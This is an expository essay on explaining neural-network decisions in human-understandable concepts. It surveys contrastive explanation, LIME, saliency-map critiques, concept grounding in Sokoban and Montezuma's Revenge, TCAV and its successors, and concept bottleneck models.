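# Explaining neural-network decisions in concepts that users understand

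## What it means to explain a network's decision in the user's own terms

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of learned arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way are its internal representation, and their values for a particular input are called activations. Researchers call these numbers inscrutable because a person cannot tell what they mean by looking at them. Explaining a network's decision in the user's own terms means accounting for it with concepts, which are properties of the input or the situation that the user can name and recognise, such as "striped" or "skull on the left". Such an explanation is post hoc if it explains an already trained system without changing how that system decides.

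In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) give an example from a modified version of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent (the program playing the game) starts on the highest platform and has to reach a key. It goes down to the lowest level, jumps over a skull and reaches the key. A user watching this asks why it did not simply walk left.

Suppose a network chose the jump. Its activations would be a complete answer but useless to the user. A saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that most influenced the output, might highlight the area around the skull, but the user would learn only that the skull influenced the choice. The answer could instead be a sentence, such as "Moving left fails here because there is a skull on the left." The absence of a skull is then a precondition for moving left, meaning that it must hold for the move to be possible. Sreedharan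 and colleagues find such preconditions by sampling nearby game states and checking which of the user's concepts are present whenever the move works.

They call the gap between the user's terms and the system's representation a vocabulary mismatch. They argue that showing the user what happens when the figure walks left would not reliably close the gap, because watching takes effort and the user may still not see why the move was invalid.

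The game also differs from the tasks on which most explanation methods were developed. Labelling a photograph takes one decision, while playing the game involves sequential decisions, where each action changes the situations that come later. The rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation is its policy. People who watch an agent play tend to ask about whole courses of action.

### What a why-question asks for

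"Walk left" is a foil, the alternative that the questioner had in mind. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and one of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened and not another, even when they leave the other thing unsaid. In his example, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" answers someone who expected the door to stay shut, but not someone who wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain that equally well. Similarly, Sreedharan and colleagues imagine a user who asks why the agent did not attack the skull. The answer has to mention cost, because an attack costs at least 500 and the agent's entire plan costs 20.

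A foil also reduces how much the explainer has to explain. Miller takes this argument from the philosopher Peter Lipton and applies it to a toy classifier of arthropods. Having six legs is enough to explain why a picture shows a beetle rather than a spider, but explaining why it shows a beetle without a foil also requires the eyes, the wings and the missing sting. Miller also finds that people rarely want that much and are content to select one or two causes. Sreedharan and colleagues follow this finding by reporting a single missing precondition even if several are missing.

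Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who argue that not every why-question implies a foil, because people sometimes ask out of curiosity how a fact came about. He also cites an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon that supports the role of contrast, at least in classification. Participants who had to explain why a robot belonged to a category picked out the features that set the category apart, while participants who only had to describe the robots listed significantly more features. Users often don't state their foil, so Sreedharan and colleagues have them propose an alternative plan. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on explanation in AI planning, treats any plan that fits the user's understanding of the robot as a possible foil.

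Contrast identifies the question being asked. To describe what the answer should mention, Miller relies on the psychologist Bertram Malle. People explain accidents by their causes and deliberate acts mostly by reasons, meaning what the person wanted and believed. For deliberate acts, they sometimes cite the background of those reasons, such as character or culture, or the skills and circumstances that let the act succeed. In this everyday psychology, actions have preconditions and effects. AI planning programs describe actions in nearly the same format, which Sreedharan and colleagues give as a reason for using it.

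People apply these habits to things without minds. In 1944 Heider and Simmel showed viewers a film of two triangles and a circle moving, and the viewers described the shapes' intentions and emotions. Miller infers that users will expect the same kind of explanation from machines. He cautions that everyday psychology describes how people think they think. It may be wrong about people, and there is even less reason to assume it is right about a network.

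Recent evidence supports Malle and complicates Miller's account of contrastive explanation. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), participants judged explanations of driving in 14 scenarios. They rated explanations by purpose significantly higher than counterfactual ones, and how purposeful an explanation seemed to them best predicted how good and how trustworthy they found it. It made no difference whether a person or a computer drove the car. The result does not refute Miller, because a counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened under other conditions, which is not quite the same as explaining why one thing happened rather than another. But it suggests that some users would prefer "it is trying to get to the key" to an explanation that mentions the skull.

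### Surrogates and saliency maps

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known way to explain a single-shot decision, as a method for any classifier. LIME builds a surrogate, a simpler model that only has to imitate the original near the input in question. The user reads the explanation from the surrogate.

With a photograph, LIME first cuts the picture into patches of similar pixels and describes it as a row of ones and zeros, one for each patch, where zero means that the patch is greyed out. It then makes many altered copies with random patches greyed out, runs the original classifier on each, and fits a linear model to the results. Copies that resemble the original photograph count for more. Writing f for the classifier and g for the surrogate, LIME looks for the g that minimises

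L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), with L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where the sum runs over the altered copies z, z′ is the row of ones and zeros for a copy, π(z) is its closeness to the original, and Ω penalises complexity. In practice Ω caps the number of patches that may appear in the answer. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation.

LIME already separates the terms of the explanation from those of the computation, since the classifier need not work with patches. Patches are sometimes enough to help users see what a classifier relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards,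 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

So showing people which parts of an image influenced a network can sometimes tell them what it was responding to. In this experiment, however, the students supplied the word "snow" themselves, and the marked background had one obvious reading. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that patches can't explain some decisions. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch can express that, because the colour belongs to the whole picture. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the random sampling around the input makes LIME's explanations uncertain.

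Saliency maps are harder to interpret for an agent that acts over time, because a bright region in a frame has to stand for something like a strategy. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about agents trained by reward. Those 11 papers made 46 claims based on the maps. Forty of the claims used the highlighted area to infer what the agent had learned, and only three came with any further experiment.

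Atrey and colleagues then ran their own experiments on agents they trained to play two Atari games. Saliency methods usually blur or mask pixels, which produces images the game would never show. Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game instead.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out a wall of bricks. A popular belief was that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, and a saliency map that is bright around the tunnel seems to confirm this. Atrey and colleagues found that this brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's location. When they shifted the bricks sideways with the tunnel intact, the brightness around it weakened if the tunnel moved left and grew if it moved right.

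In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues tried freezing the score, making it count down, resetting it at intervals and replacing it with random numbers. The agent did worse, to differing degrees, but the maps hardly changed. Moving enemies nearer or farther also had almost no effect on how strongly the maps highlighted them, although they had seemed to light up as they came close.

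One study concludes that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent but cannot settle them. It tested only one training method and two games, and it describes its choice of model as arbitrary, so the particular findings may not carry over to other agents. The underlying difficulty, that many concepts can occupy the same pixels, probably does carry over. For example, highlighting around a skull fits an agent that avoids skulls equally as well as one that uses the skull as a landmark for finding a key.

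### Convincing explanations and correct ones

An explanation in words can persuade people and still be wrong about the system. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the decision, from plausibility, the degree to which it convinces people.

An explanation can help users without being faithful to how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would do better work with this system because the punctuation highlights would put them off the wrong answers, even though no highlight has anything to do with how the system reached its answer. Better performance in a user study is therefore no evidence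 of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also think it is pointless to demand perfect faithfulness, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose something. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs.

Miller allows that, if the purpose is to win a person's trust, a convincing but less likely explanation may be better than the true cause. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue because persuasion serves the explainer. The paper's position seems sounder for decisions about people's liberty or health.

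The skull answer states a fact about the game, according to the agent's model of it. This fact explains the agent's choice only if the agent decides soundly on the basis of that model, as Sreedharan and colleagues assume. Someone could give the same answer for an agent that had merely learned a habit of jumping at that spot. The answer would still be true of the game, but it would be what Miller calls a justification, which gives a reason why a decision is good without claiming to describe how it was made.

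### The argument for a symbolic interface

In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) generalize the approach of the skull example. They argue that an AI system should offer a symbolic interface through which it takes advice and gives explanations in human terms, whether or not it reasons in symbols internally.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue by elimination that systems should translate their representations into symbols that already mean something to the user. Systems that learn their own representations often outperform systems that use human-designed ones, but are inscrutable. People could learn to understand those representations, though Kambhampati and colleagues dismiss this in passing as a poor way to design our future. People and systems could also exchange raw data such as images, videos and motion trajectories, but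 they think this imposes an "intolerably high cognitive load" once a task involves long sequences and explicit rules. They would keep pictures and demonstrations alongside the symbols.

The argument depends heavily on the claim about cognitive load, for which Kambhampati and colleagues cite no study. They conjecture that humans may have evolved symbolic language because of the burden of exchanging raw signals. A study reported in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) partly supports the claim. It asked 50 people whether an image classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed below it. With saliency maps, 52 per cent answered correctly, about what guessing would give, while almost everyone did with scores for the two concepts. The students who spotted the snow are a counterexample. Both studies also concerned single-shot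 decisions and measured whether people got the right answer, not how much effort it took. "Intolerable" is stronger than these results support, though it is fair to say that raw highlights often leave people guessing.

The proposal also assumes that abstractions a machine forms for its own use are unlikely to match human ones. That is a reasonable default, but the proposal cannot work if they don't match at all. Grounding, which links a concept's name to the system's data, usually requires a classifier that detects whether the concept is present. Kambhampati and colleagues expect to train such classifiers partly on the system's own representation, which can only work if that representation encodes the concept in some form.

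They also need the user's vocabulary to be rich enough, but they concede that any starting list of concepts will usually be incomplete and that the classifiers will make mistakes. With systems that outperform humans, they add, people may have no adequate words at all, and the system would then have to teach them new concepts. They cite a 2021 analysis of the concepts that the chess program AlphaZero had learned as a first step in that direction.

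A rival view holds that people should study a network's internal representations directly rather than rely on translations into familiar words. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this when they try to work out what computations the parts of a network perform. Such a translation leaves out anything the network uses that the words don't cover, possibly without anyone noticing, and it is hard to check without examining the representations themselves.

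Much of the disagreement depends on who is asking for the explanation. A player who wants to know about the skull won't learn to read activations and doesn't need to, but an engineer who must decide whether the sentence about the skull is true of this particular agent may have to read them.

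## Collecting users' concepts and recognising them in the system's data

Before a program can use the concept "skull on the left" in an explanation to a player, someone has to supply the concept and link it to the game's data. Sreedharan and colleagues first elicit concepts from experts or from people who have played the game or watched the agent. For each concept, they gather positive examples, in which it is present, and negative examples, in which it is absent, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier's input can be the game state or the activations of the agent's network. Finally, they estimate the classifier's error rate on examples not used in training.

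The classifier should pick out what the user means by the word. Kambhampati and colleagues think labels from crowd workers are good enough for everyday words, because people mostly agree on what they mean, apart from some cultural variation. In specialised fields, they would collect examples from whoever proposed the concept.

Even a small error rate matters, because the simplest search for preconditions discards a concept after finding one state where the action works and the concept seems to be absent. A single miss by a classifier is therefore enough to discard the true precondition. If a classifier overlooks a concept in 1 per cent of the states that contain it, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss over 100 such states is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. This problem occurred in Montezuma's Revenge, where the classifiers were 99.72 per cent accurate on average.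 Misses by some of the weaker ones eliminated the true precondition and left no candidates.

Sreedharan and colleagues therefore treat a classifier's output as evidence about the concept. If c means that the concept is present and o that the classifier reports it, then for any sampled state

P(o) = P(o | c) · P(c) + P(o | not c) · P(not c)

The held-out examples provide estimates of the classifier's reliability, P(o | c) and P(o | not c). When an unreliable classifier misses a concept, this only lowers the probability that the concept is a precondition, and the search drops the concept if that probability falls below 0.01.

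The system also uses an empty list of candidates to detect that the user's vocabulary is too small. It could then ask for more concepts, perhaps with a saliency map to show which part of the screen the user should describe. But in Montezuma's Revenge the list became empty even though it had included the right concept, so a designer has to rule out classifier errors before the system asks the user for more concepts.

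For networks that make single-shot decisions, Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score that serves a similar purpose. It measures how much of the network's accuracy survives when only the concepts are available:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance)

In one example, the model outputs whether an odd number of m independent yes-or-no features are present. The score is 1 if all m features are used as concepts, but it drops to 0 if any one is left out, because the remaining features predict the output no better than a guess. Users who see a low score know that they should label more concepts, but not which ones.

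### The Sokoban survey

Sreedharan and colleagues tried the whole procedure on two variants of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target square. The first has a switch, and in the version that participants played, each push carries a penalty of 10 instead of 1 while the switch is off. The second has pink cells, and pushing the box from one of them carries a penalty of 10.

The participants were graduate students unfamiliar with the research. The researchers used three examples from Pac-Man to explain what they meant by a concept. The students then played in a web browser and described the concepts they thought mattered for particular actions, such as pushing the box. Six participants produced 25 distinct concepts for the switch variant, and seven produced 38 for the variant with pink cells.

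The researchers merged descriptions that seemed to mean the same thing, set aside answers that described strategies rather than situations, and dropped four concepts they could not understand. They wrote a script to recognise each remaining concept and ran the scripts on 1,000 episodes of sampled play. They kept the concepts that appeared often enough, which left 18 for the switch variant and 32 for the pink-cell variant. The concepts had about 200 positive examples each on average, and all other sampled states served as negative examples. Image-recognition networks trained on 70 per cent of this data reached average accuracies of 99.46 and 99.34 per cent on the rest.

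These figures make the method look better than it is. A Sokoban screen contains a few kinds of object on a grid, and the game always draws each kind the same way, without the changes in lighting, angle and background that make photographs harder to classify. Negative examples also greatly outnumber positive ones. If 200 out of 10,000 states contain a concept, a classifier that always outputs "absent" is 98 per cent accurate but never detects the concept.

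The concepts the classifiers learned may also differ from the participants' own. Scripts supplied the labels, so the accuracies show how well the networks reproduced the researchers' interpretation of the participants' words, and the participants might have labelled some states differently. When the researchers later tested explanations on other students, they first had them study five concepts and take a quiz that matched new game states to those concepts. This was a sensible precaution, but it taught the students the system's definitions, although the aim was for the system to learn what users mean by their words.

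Many of the users' concepts still overlapped after the merging, and some described the same thing. The experiments nevertheless treated the concepts as independent to simplify the calculations. Overlap can also make an explanation name the wrong concept, because when two concepts almost always occur together, sampled game states hardly show which one raises the cost of a push.

### Vocabularies that someone else has built

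Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that supplying every concept would tire a single user. They suggest a shared database for each domain and point to one that Carrie Cai and colleagues built for medicine in 2019. Experts supply the concepts once, and Kambhampati and colleagues note that the effort can then be spread across many systems and users. The experts will understand these concepts, but a patient who gets an explanation in the same terms may face a new vocabulary mismatch.

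Object detectors take even less work to use for everyday scenes, as do programs that produce scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture and the relations between them. Crowd workers have already labelled the training images, so a developer can use these tools without collecting anything. The labels are ordinary words that most people understand. But a detector trained on everyday photographs won't recognise a switch that makes boxes easier to push.

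Researchers can also compile the list of concepts automatically. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys methods that take candidate concepts from ConceptNet (a database of general knowledge), from the 20,000 most common English words or from the language model GPT-3. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to propose visual attributes for each class that an image classifier can output, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. A second model, GroundedSAM, searches the class's images for regions that match each phrase. The method keeps a concept if it appears in at least 15 per cent of the images and the marked regions overlap sufficiently with the object. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, this left 3,602 concepts.

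No person labels anything in this process, so the main drawbacks are computing time and undetected mistakes. If GroundedSAM marks the wrong region, the method learns the wrong concept under a familiar name. The overlap requirement seems to favour parts of the object over its surroundings, so it could exclude concepts that users would want to know about, such as the snow that Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier relied on. Elisha and colleagues warn that social biases in the language model could end up in the explanations.

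They also tested whether 58 participants could recognise the concepts from example images, and 70 per cent of the concepts were recognisable. Starting with an English phrase therefore does not guarantee that people will recognise the concept in the regions that the method collects.

### Concepts found in the network and named afterwards

Other methods start from the network and look for recurring patterns in what it computes. ACE, which Lee and colleagues describe, takes images of one class, cuts them into segments at several scales and groups similar segments into clusters. Each cluster is an unnamed candidate concept that a person has to inspect to find out what it shows. Elisha and colleagues found that only about half of ACE's concepts were recognisable, though they were comparing it with their own method.

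CRAFT, a method from 2023, factorises a table of activations that has a row for each piece of an image. It approximates the table as the product of two smaller ones without negative numbers. One contains recurring patterns, and the other contains how strongly each pattern appears in each piece. ACE and CRAFT both look for concepts one class at a time, so they may find a wheel once for buses and again for cars without connecting the two.

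Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning one large dictionary for all classes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation x as

x ≈ uV

where each row of V is a candidate concept and u says how much of each concept to use. Training forces almost all the entries of u to be zero. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, use dictionaries of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which at most 8, 16 or 32 can be active at any one position in the image. Their method isn't purely post hoc, because the network computes its answer from the rewritten activations. This costs less than 3 per cent in accuracy.

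Thirty-eight volunteers rated a random sample of these concepts as much more interpretable than the individual channels of a comparable network. Some concepts made sense only when the relevant pixels were marked in the pictures. Marking them raised the rating of one concept, an upward-facing curve, by 2.5 points on a five-point scale.

A recognised pattern still has to be named. An early solution, Network Dissection, compares where a unit of the network is active with where annotators have marked a concept. It divides the area of overlap by the total area the two cover, and gives the unit the concept's name if the result is high enough. This works only for concepts that have been annotated. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show that a standard set of part labels has no entry for one of their concepts, a ship's mast, and is too coarse for another, the blaze on a dog's face.

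CLIP-Dissect doesn't need the annotations. It uses CLIP, a model that can measure how well a text fits an image, to search a list of common English words for the best match. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied it to the concepts behind a misclassified picture of basketball players, it produced the names "balls" and "jerseys", which fit. But it gave the name "flexible" to the concept they call "limbs", and "rugby" to the concept of a person in a shirt. These names were already the best of the top three suggestions. A user who saw only the word "flexible" would not know what the network had responded to.

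Lee and colleagues describe a method that labels units with logical combinations such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". These labels match a unit's activity more closely than single words, but the user has to work out what the combination refers to. Automatic discovery saves people the work of collecting concepts, but someone still needs to check that the results mean anything.

### How much depends on the examples

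When a method explains a network through labelled examples, the explanation may reflect the examples more than the network. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, using a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained the classifier twice with each of three methods, once using concept labels from ADE20k (19,733 images) and once using labels from Pascal (10,103 images).

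The first method was a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the concepts in a picture. The most important concepts for "corn field" included field, plant and sky with ADE20k, but tire, dog and water with Pascal. Network Dissection gave about half of 123 units very different names depending on the collection (60 in the paper's main text, 69 in its appendix). For example, it labelled one unit a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Few of the units with different names responded strongly to both of their supposed concepts, so the names did not differ simply because the units had two meanings.

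The third method used concept activation vectors, the directions in a network's activations that separate examples with a concept from examples without it. For 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vector from ADE20k with the one from Pascal, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was below 0.1, although the vectors detected their concepts well within the collection each came from.

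They suspect that the contents of the collections are responsible. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close-ups of a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. They advise using examples that resemble the network's training data.

Newer methods largely follow this advice. Elisha and colleagues cut their examples from images in the classifier's own dataset, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues train their autoencoders on ImageNet, the same dataset used to train the networks they explain. This removes the mismatch when a network's training data is available, but outsiders who want to explain a company's network often don't have that data.

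### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

Explaining "bathroom" by "bathtub" suggests that the network recognises the bathtub and infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is doubtful if bathtubs are harder to learn than bathrooms. To measure how hard each concept is to learn, they trained a simple classifier for it on the features of a standard image network. They scored each classifier by average precision, adjusted for how rare the concept is. This measure gives little credit for recognising that a concept is absent.

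The median score was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes they were supposed to explain. For a collection of bird photographs, the medians were 2.3 per cent for the concepts and 65.9 per cent for the species. The scene "bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, and the five concepts that mattered most in its explanation all scored lower, from 39.9 per cent for toilet to 9.6 per cent for screen door. Each of ten randomly chosen scenes had at least one concept in its explanation that scored lower than the scene itself.

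These scores can't be compared directly with the 99 per cent from Sokoban, because the measures differ, but they suggest that grounding is much harder in photographs. A shortage of data may also make the concepts look worse than they are. Some had little more than ten positive examples, whereas the scene classifier learned from a far larger collection of images. Whatever the reason, an explanation should not cite bathtubs if the method cannot detect them reliably.

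Elisha and colleagues address the problem in part by dropping concepts that GroundedSAM rarely finds. This tests whether GroundedSAM can find a concept, not whether the classifier has learned it. They also check how closely each concept's vector matches the classifier's activations on held-out regions, and report an average similarity of 0.68 for one network, against 0.53 for ACE. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because their concepts come from the network's own activations, but those concepts still have to be named.

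### How many concepts people can handle

Some explanations are too long. One that Ramaswamy and colleagues show for "bedroom" adds up 37 concepts, beginning with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky. They recruited 125 people online to find out what users can do with such sums. Three groups ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, saw the resulting scores for four possible classes, and guessed which class the network had chosen. A fourth group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

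| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present concepts recognised | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

The researchers had picked photographs for which ticking the concepts correctly would always lead to the right class, so the wrong answers came from people missing concepts or seeing ones that weren't there. The concepts helped people hardly any more than example images did, and the example images took less time.

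Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how many of the network's predictions each one accounted for. Eighty-two per cent chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is the upper limit. Their evidence for that exact number is thin, since nobody had to work with more than 32 concepts and performance declined gradually. The participants also knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect that developers might accept longer explanations if they were more accurate.

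The limit applies to what the user has to read, and the vocabulary can be much larger. Sreedharan and colleagues searched 64 candidates (the 32 concepts and their negations) for the pink-cell variant of Sokoban, but their explanations mention only the few that account for the extra cost. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues likewise pick out six concepts from a dictionary of thousands to explain the misclassified basketball picture. With vocabularies this large, the method has to select the few concepts that influenced the decision enough to mention.

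## Explaining a single decision by the concepts that influenced it

A network can encode a concept without using it. If a simple classifier can tell from the network's activations whether a picture contains stripes, the network encodes stripes, but it may still have recognised a zebra by its mane. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a way to test whether a concept affects the output. Many later methods build on it.

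### How TCAV works

The analyst picks a layer and splits the network there. The first part turns an input x into activations f(x), and the second part turns them into a score h(f(x)) for a class such as "zebra". The analyst then runs pictures of striped things and pictures of random things through the first part, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

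Next, the analyst measures how the zebra score changes when a picture's activations move slightly along v. Kim and colleagues call this the conceptual sensitivity:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h contains one number per unit of the layer, which is the rate at which the zebra score rises with that unit's activation. Suppose that the layer has only two units, the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the vector for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6). Then

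S(x) = 0.5 × 0.8 + (−0.2) × 0.6 = 0.28

so a step of 0.1 along v would raise the zebra score by about 0.028.

The sensitivity describes one picture. To describe a class, Kim and colleagues count how often it is positive:

TCAV score = (zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra pictures)

If 80 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. This score doesn't show whether a particular photograph was among the 80. It also ignores the size of each sensitivity and counts only its sign. If the 80 positive sensitivities were all 0.001 and the 20 negative ones were all −5, the score would still be 0.8, even though a step towards "striped" would lower the network's zebra score on average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a measure could take size into account, but they chose this one because it is easy to interpret across a class.

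For a single photograph, the analyst could report S(x), but this measures how slightly more stripiness would change the zebra score, while the user wants to know whether the stripes already in the picture influenced the decision. If the stripes are so clear that making them clearer would no longer raise the score, S(x) will be near zero even though the network relied on them. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) mentions a variant that aggregates the gradients between a baseline and the picture's activations, which should reduce this problem.

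### Ruling out meaningless vectors

Training on any two sets of pictures produces a vector, even if nothing distinguishes the sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random pictures each time, and calculate a TCAV score from each vector. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the average expected from a meaningless concept. Swapping two random sets reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3, so scores from random sets average out at 0.5. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, instead compared each concept's scores with those of random vectors.

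The test removes some misleading results. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test, and "striped" ranked first with every vector that passed. But a significant score can still be close to 0.5. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 over 500 runs is more than three standard errors from 0.5, so it would pass.

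Kim and colleagues found that "red" mattered for fire engines and "female" for aprons, though nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. They also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a scale from 0 to 4. A kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2 had a relatively high score for level 1. The network often mistook level 1 for level 2, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight. A score for a whole class suits this task because the doctor was looking for a recurring error.

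To check their method, TCAV, Kim and colleagues trained the networks used in the study where people judged whether a classifier relied on pictures or captions. They trained each network with a different share of wrong captions, then removed the captions to see how much it relied on the picture itself. For cabs and cucumbers, the two classes they report, the TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test.

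The analyst can also replace the random pictures with examples of other concepts. With a vector that separates striped textures from dotted and meshed ones, the analyst can test whether stripes in particular matter for recognizing zebras or whether any busy texture would have the same effect. Kim and colleagues use such relative vectors in many of their experiments. These vectors suit users who want to compare a concept with specific alternatives, but the resulting score depends on which alternatives the analyst chose.

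A concept's measured influence also depends on the layer where it is measured. In GoogLeNet, "striped" influenced the zebra score in earlier layers, while a concept for people's race influenced "ping-pong ball" more strongly near the output. *E-TCAV* (2026) describes disagreement between the scores at different layers. A user would normally see only "stripes matter", so whoever prepares the explanation has to decide which layer's result to report.

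### Concepts that no straight boundary can separate

TCAV requires a flat boundary between activations with the concept and activations without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that there is no reason to expect one, because the network was trained to separate classes, without labels for the concepts. For example, a layer could place tigers, lions, zebras and cows at the four corners of a square, with the two striped animals at opposite corners. A straight line could then separate any two of these classes, but no straight line could separate the tigers and zebras from the lions and cows.

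They replace the vector with a region. For any point in the layer, they measure its average closeness to the examples with the concept and subtract its average closeness to those without it. The concept's region could consist of all points where this difference is positive, and it may have several separate parts. Since this calculation is slow when there are many examples, they fit a classifier with a curved boundary (a support vector classifier with a kernel), which needs only some of the examples. A region has no single direction along which to take a derivative, so they define a new score:

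TCAR score = (zebra pictures whose activations lie in the region) / (all zebra pictures)

The new score solves the geometrical problem but no longer tests whether the concept influences the decision. It could be close to 1 for "striped" and "zebra" because zebras have stripes and the layer registers them, even if later layers don't use them. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that their scores agree better with people's concept annotations than TCAV scores do. A measure of whether the concept is present should agree with those annotations, but this doesn't show that the network uses the concept. For single pictures, they also produce a saliency map for each concept, which shows the pixels that led the network to register it.

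### Cheaper vectors and steadier scores

Training hundreds of linear classifiers for each concept takes a long time when a layer has hundreds of thousands of units. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, avoid this training. They average the activations of the concept's examples, subtract the average over all examples, including random ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the same direction as subtracting the random examples' average from the concept's average. Elisha and colleagues compute their vectors by the same subtraction, but they use examples of other concepts instead of random pictures.

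Schmalwasser and colleagues report that this is 46.4 times faster on average and up to 63.6 times, although the times they list for two of the networks give ratios above 100. For one large network, computing a vector took 6.1 seconds instead of 301.6. At that rate, 500 vectors for one concept take about 51 minutes instead of 42 hours.

They show that the shortcut finds the same direction as the linear classifier if both sets of activations follow normal distributions that spread equally in all directions and there are far more units than examples. Real activations don't satisfy these strong assumptions exactly, but the two kinds of vector were still similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.90 depending on the network (1 would mean the same direction). The two kinds also detected the concepts about equally well.

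The fast vectors changed less than the trained classifiers' vectors when the researchers replaced the random pictures. For the large network, the average similarity between repeated vectors was 0.68 for the fast vectors and 0.22 for the trained classifiers. This is partly because the concept's average stays the same from run to run. A stable vector can still represent the wrong thing if the examples all share some other property.

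Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, address a weakness that more examples don't cure. When a concept has almost no effect on a picture's class score, S(x) lands just above or just below zero depending on which examples the analyst happened to use. Schnoor and colleagues model S(x) as normally distributed around its true value μ with variance σ²/N, where N is the number of examples. The chance that the picture counts as positive is then

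P(S(x) > 0) = Φ(√N · μ / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is zero, this chance is one half for every N. The vector itself becomes more and more precise, but whether the picture counts remains a coin toss. Averaging the scores from several vectors helps, but the analyst then has to divide the examples among them, which makes each vector noisier.

They let a picture count partially. If τ is the standard deviation of S(x) across choices of examples, the picture contributes Φ(S(x)/τ), which under their assumptions is the probability that its true sensitivity is positive. With τ = 0.2, the sensitivity of 0.28 from the earlier example contributes 0.92, while a sensitivity of 0.02 contributes 0.54. TCAV would count both as 1. The new score is more repeatable, but it still doesn't measure how much the concept matters, because with enough examples τ becomes so small that even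 a tiny positive effect contributes almost 1.

### Rebuilding the classifier from concepts

Some researchers make the concepts part of the classifier itself. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict which concepts are present and then choose a label from those predictions alone. Developers need pictures labelled with concepts to train such a network, and they rarely have them. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) describes how to convert a trained network into a concept bottleneck model.

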